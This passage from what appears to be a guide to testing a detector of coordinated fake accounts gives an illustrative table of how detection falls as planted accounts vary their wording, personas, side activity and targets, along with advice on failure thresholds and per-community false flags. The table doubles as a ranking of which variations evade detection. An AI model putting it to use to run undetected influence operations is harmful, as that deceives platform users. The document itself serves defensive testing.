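The following table shows how the results might look. **All figures are illustrative and do not come from a real test.** The first column of figures uses the fixed threshold, and the others show the false flags when the threshold is set to catch exactly 80% of the planted accounts.

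| Variation, added step by step | Recall with 0.1% false flags | False flags at 80% recall: all accounts | Football fans | Campaign volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Wording | 97% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Personas and timing | 88% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Side activity | 61% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Half the targets per account | 34% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| A tenth of the targets per account | 8% | 11% | 20% | 47% |

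The tester should decide in advance what counts as failure. If the detector must reach 50% recall with 0.1% false flags, it fails once each account serves only half of the targets. Breaking down the results by community reveals a problem one step earlier, where the false-flag rate is 0.4% overall but 5% among campaign volunteers.

Reviewers should examine a sample of the apparent false flags, in case some belong to real operations. The tester should also repeat the whole test after an LLM has rewritten 10%, 30% and 50% of ordinary users' posts. If detection then fails at a lower level of variation, the detector relies on the *diverse majority* assumption.
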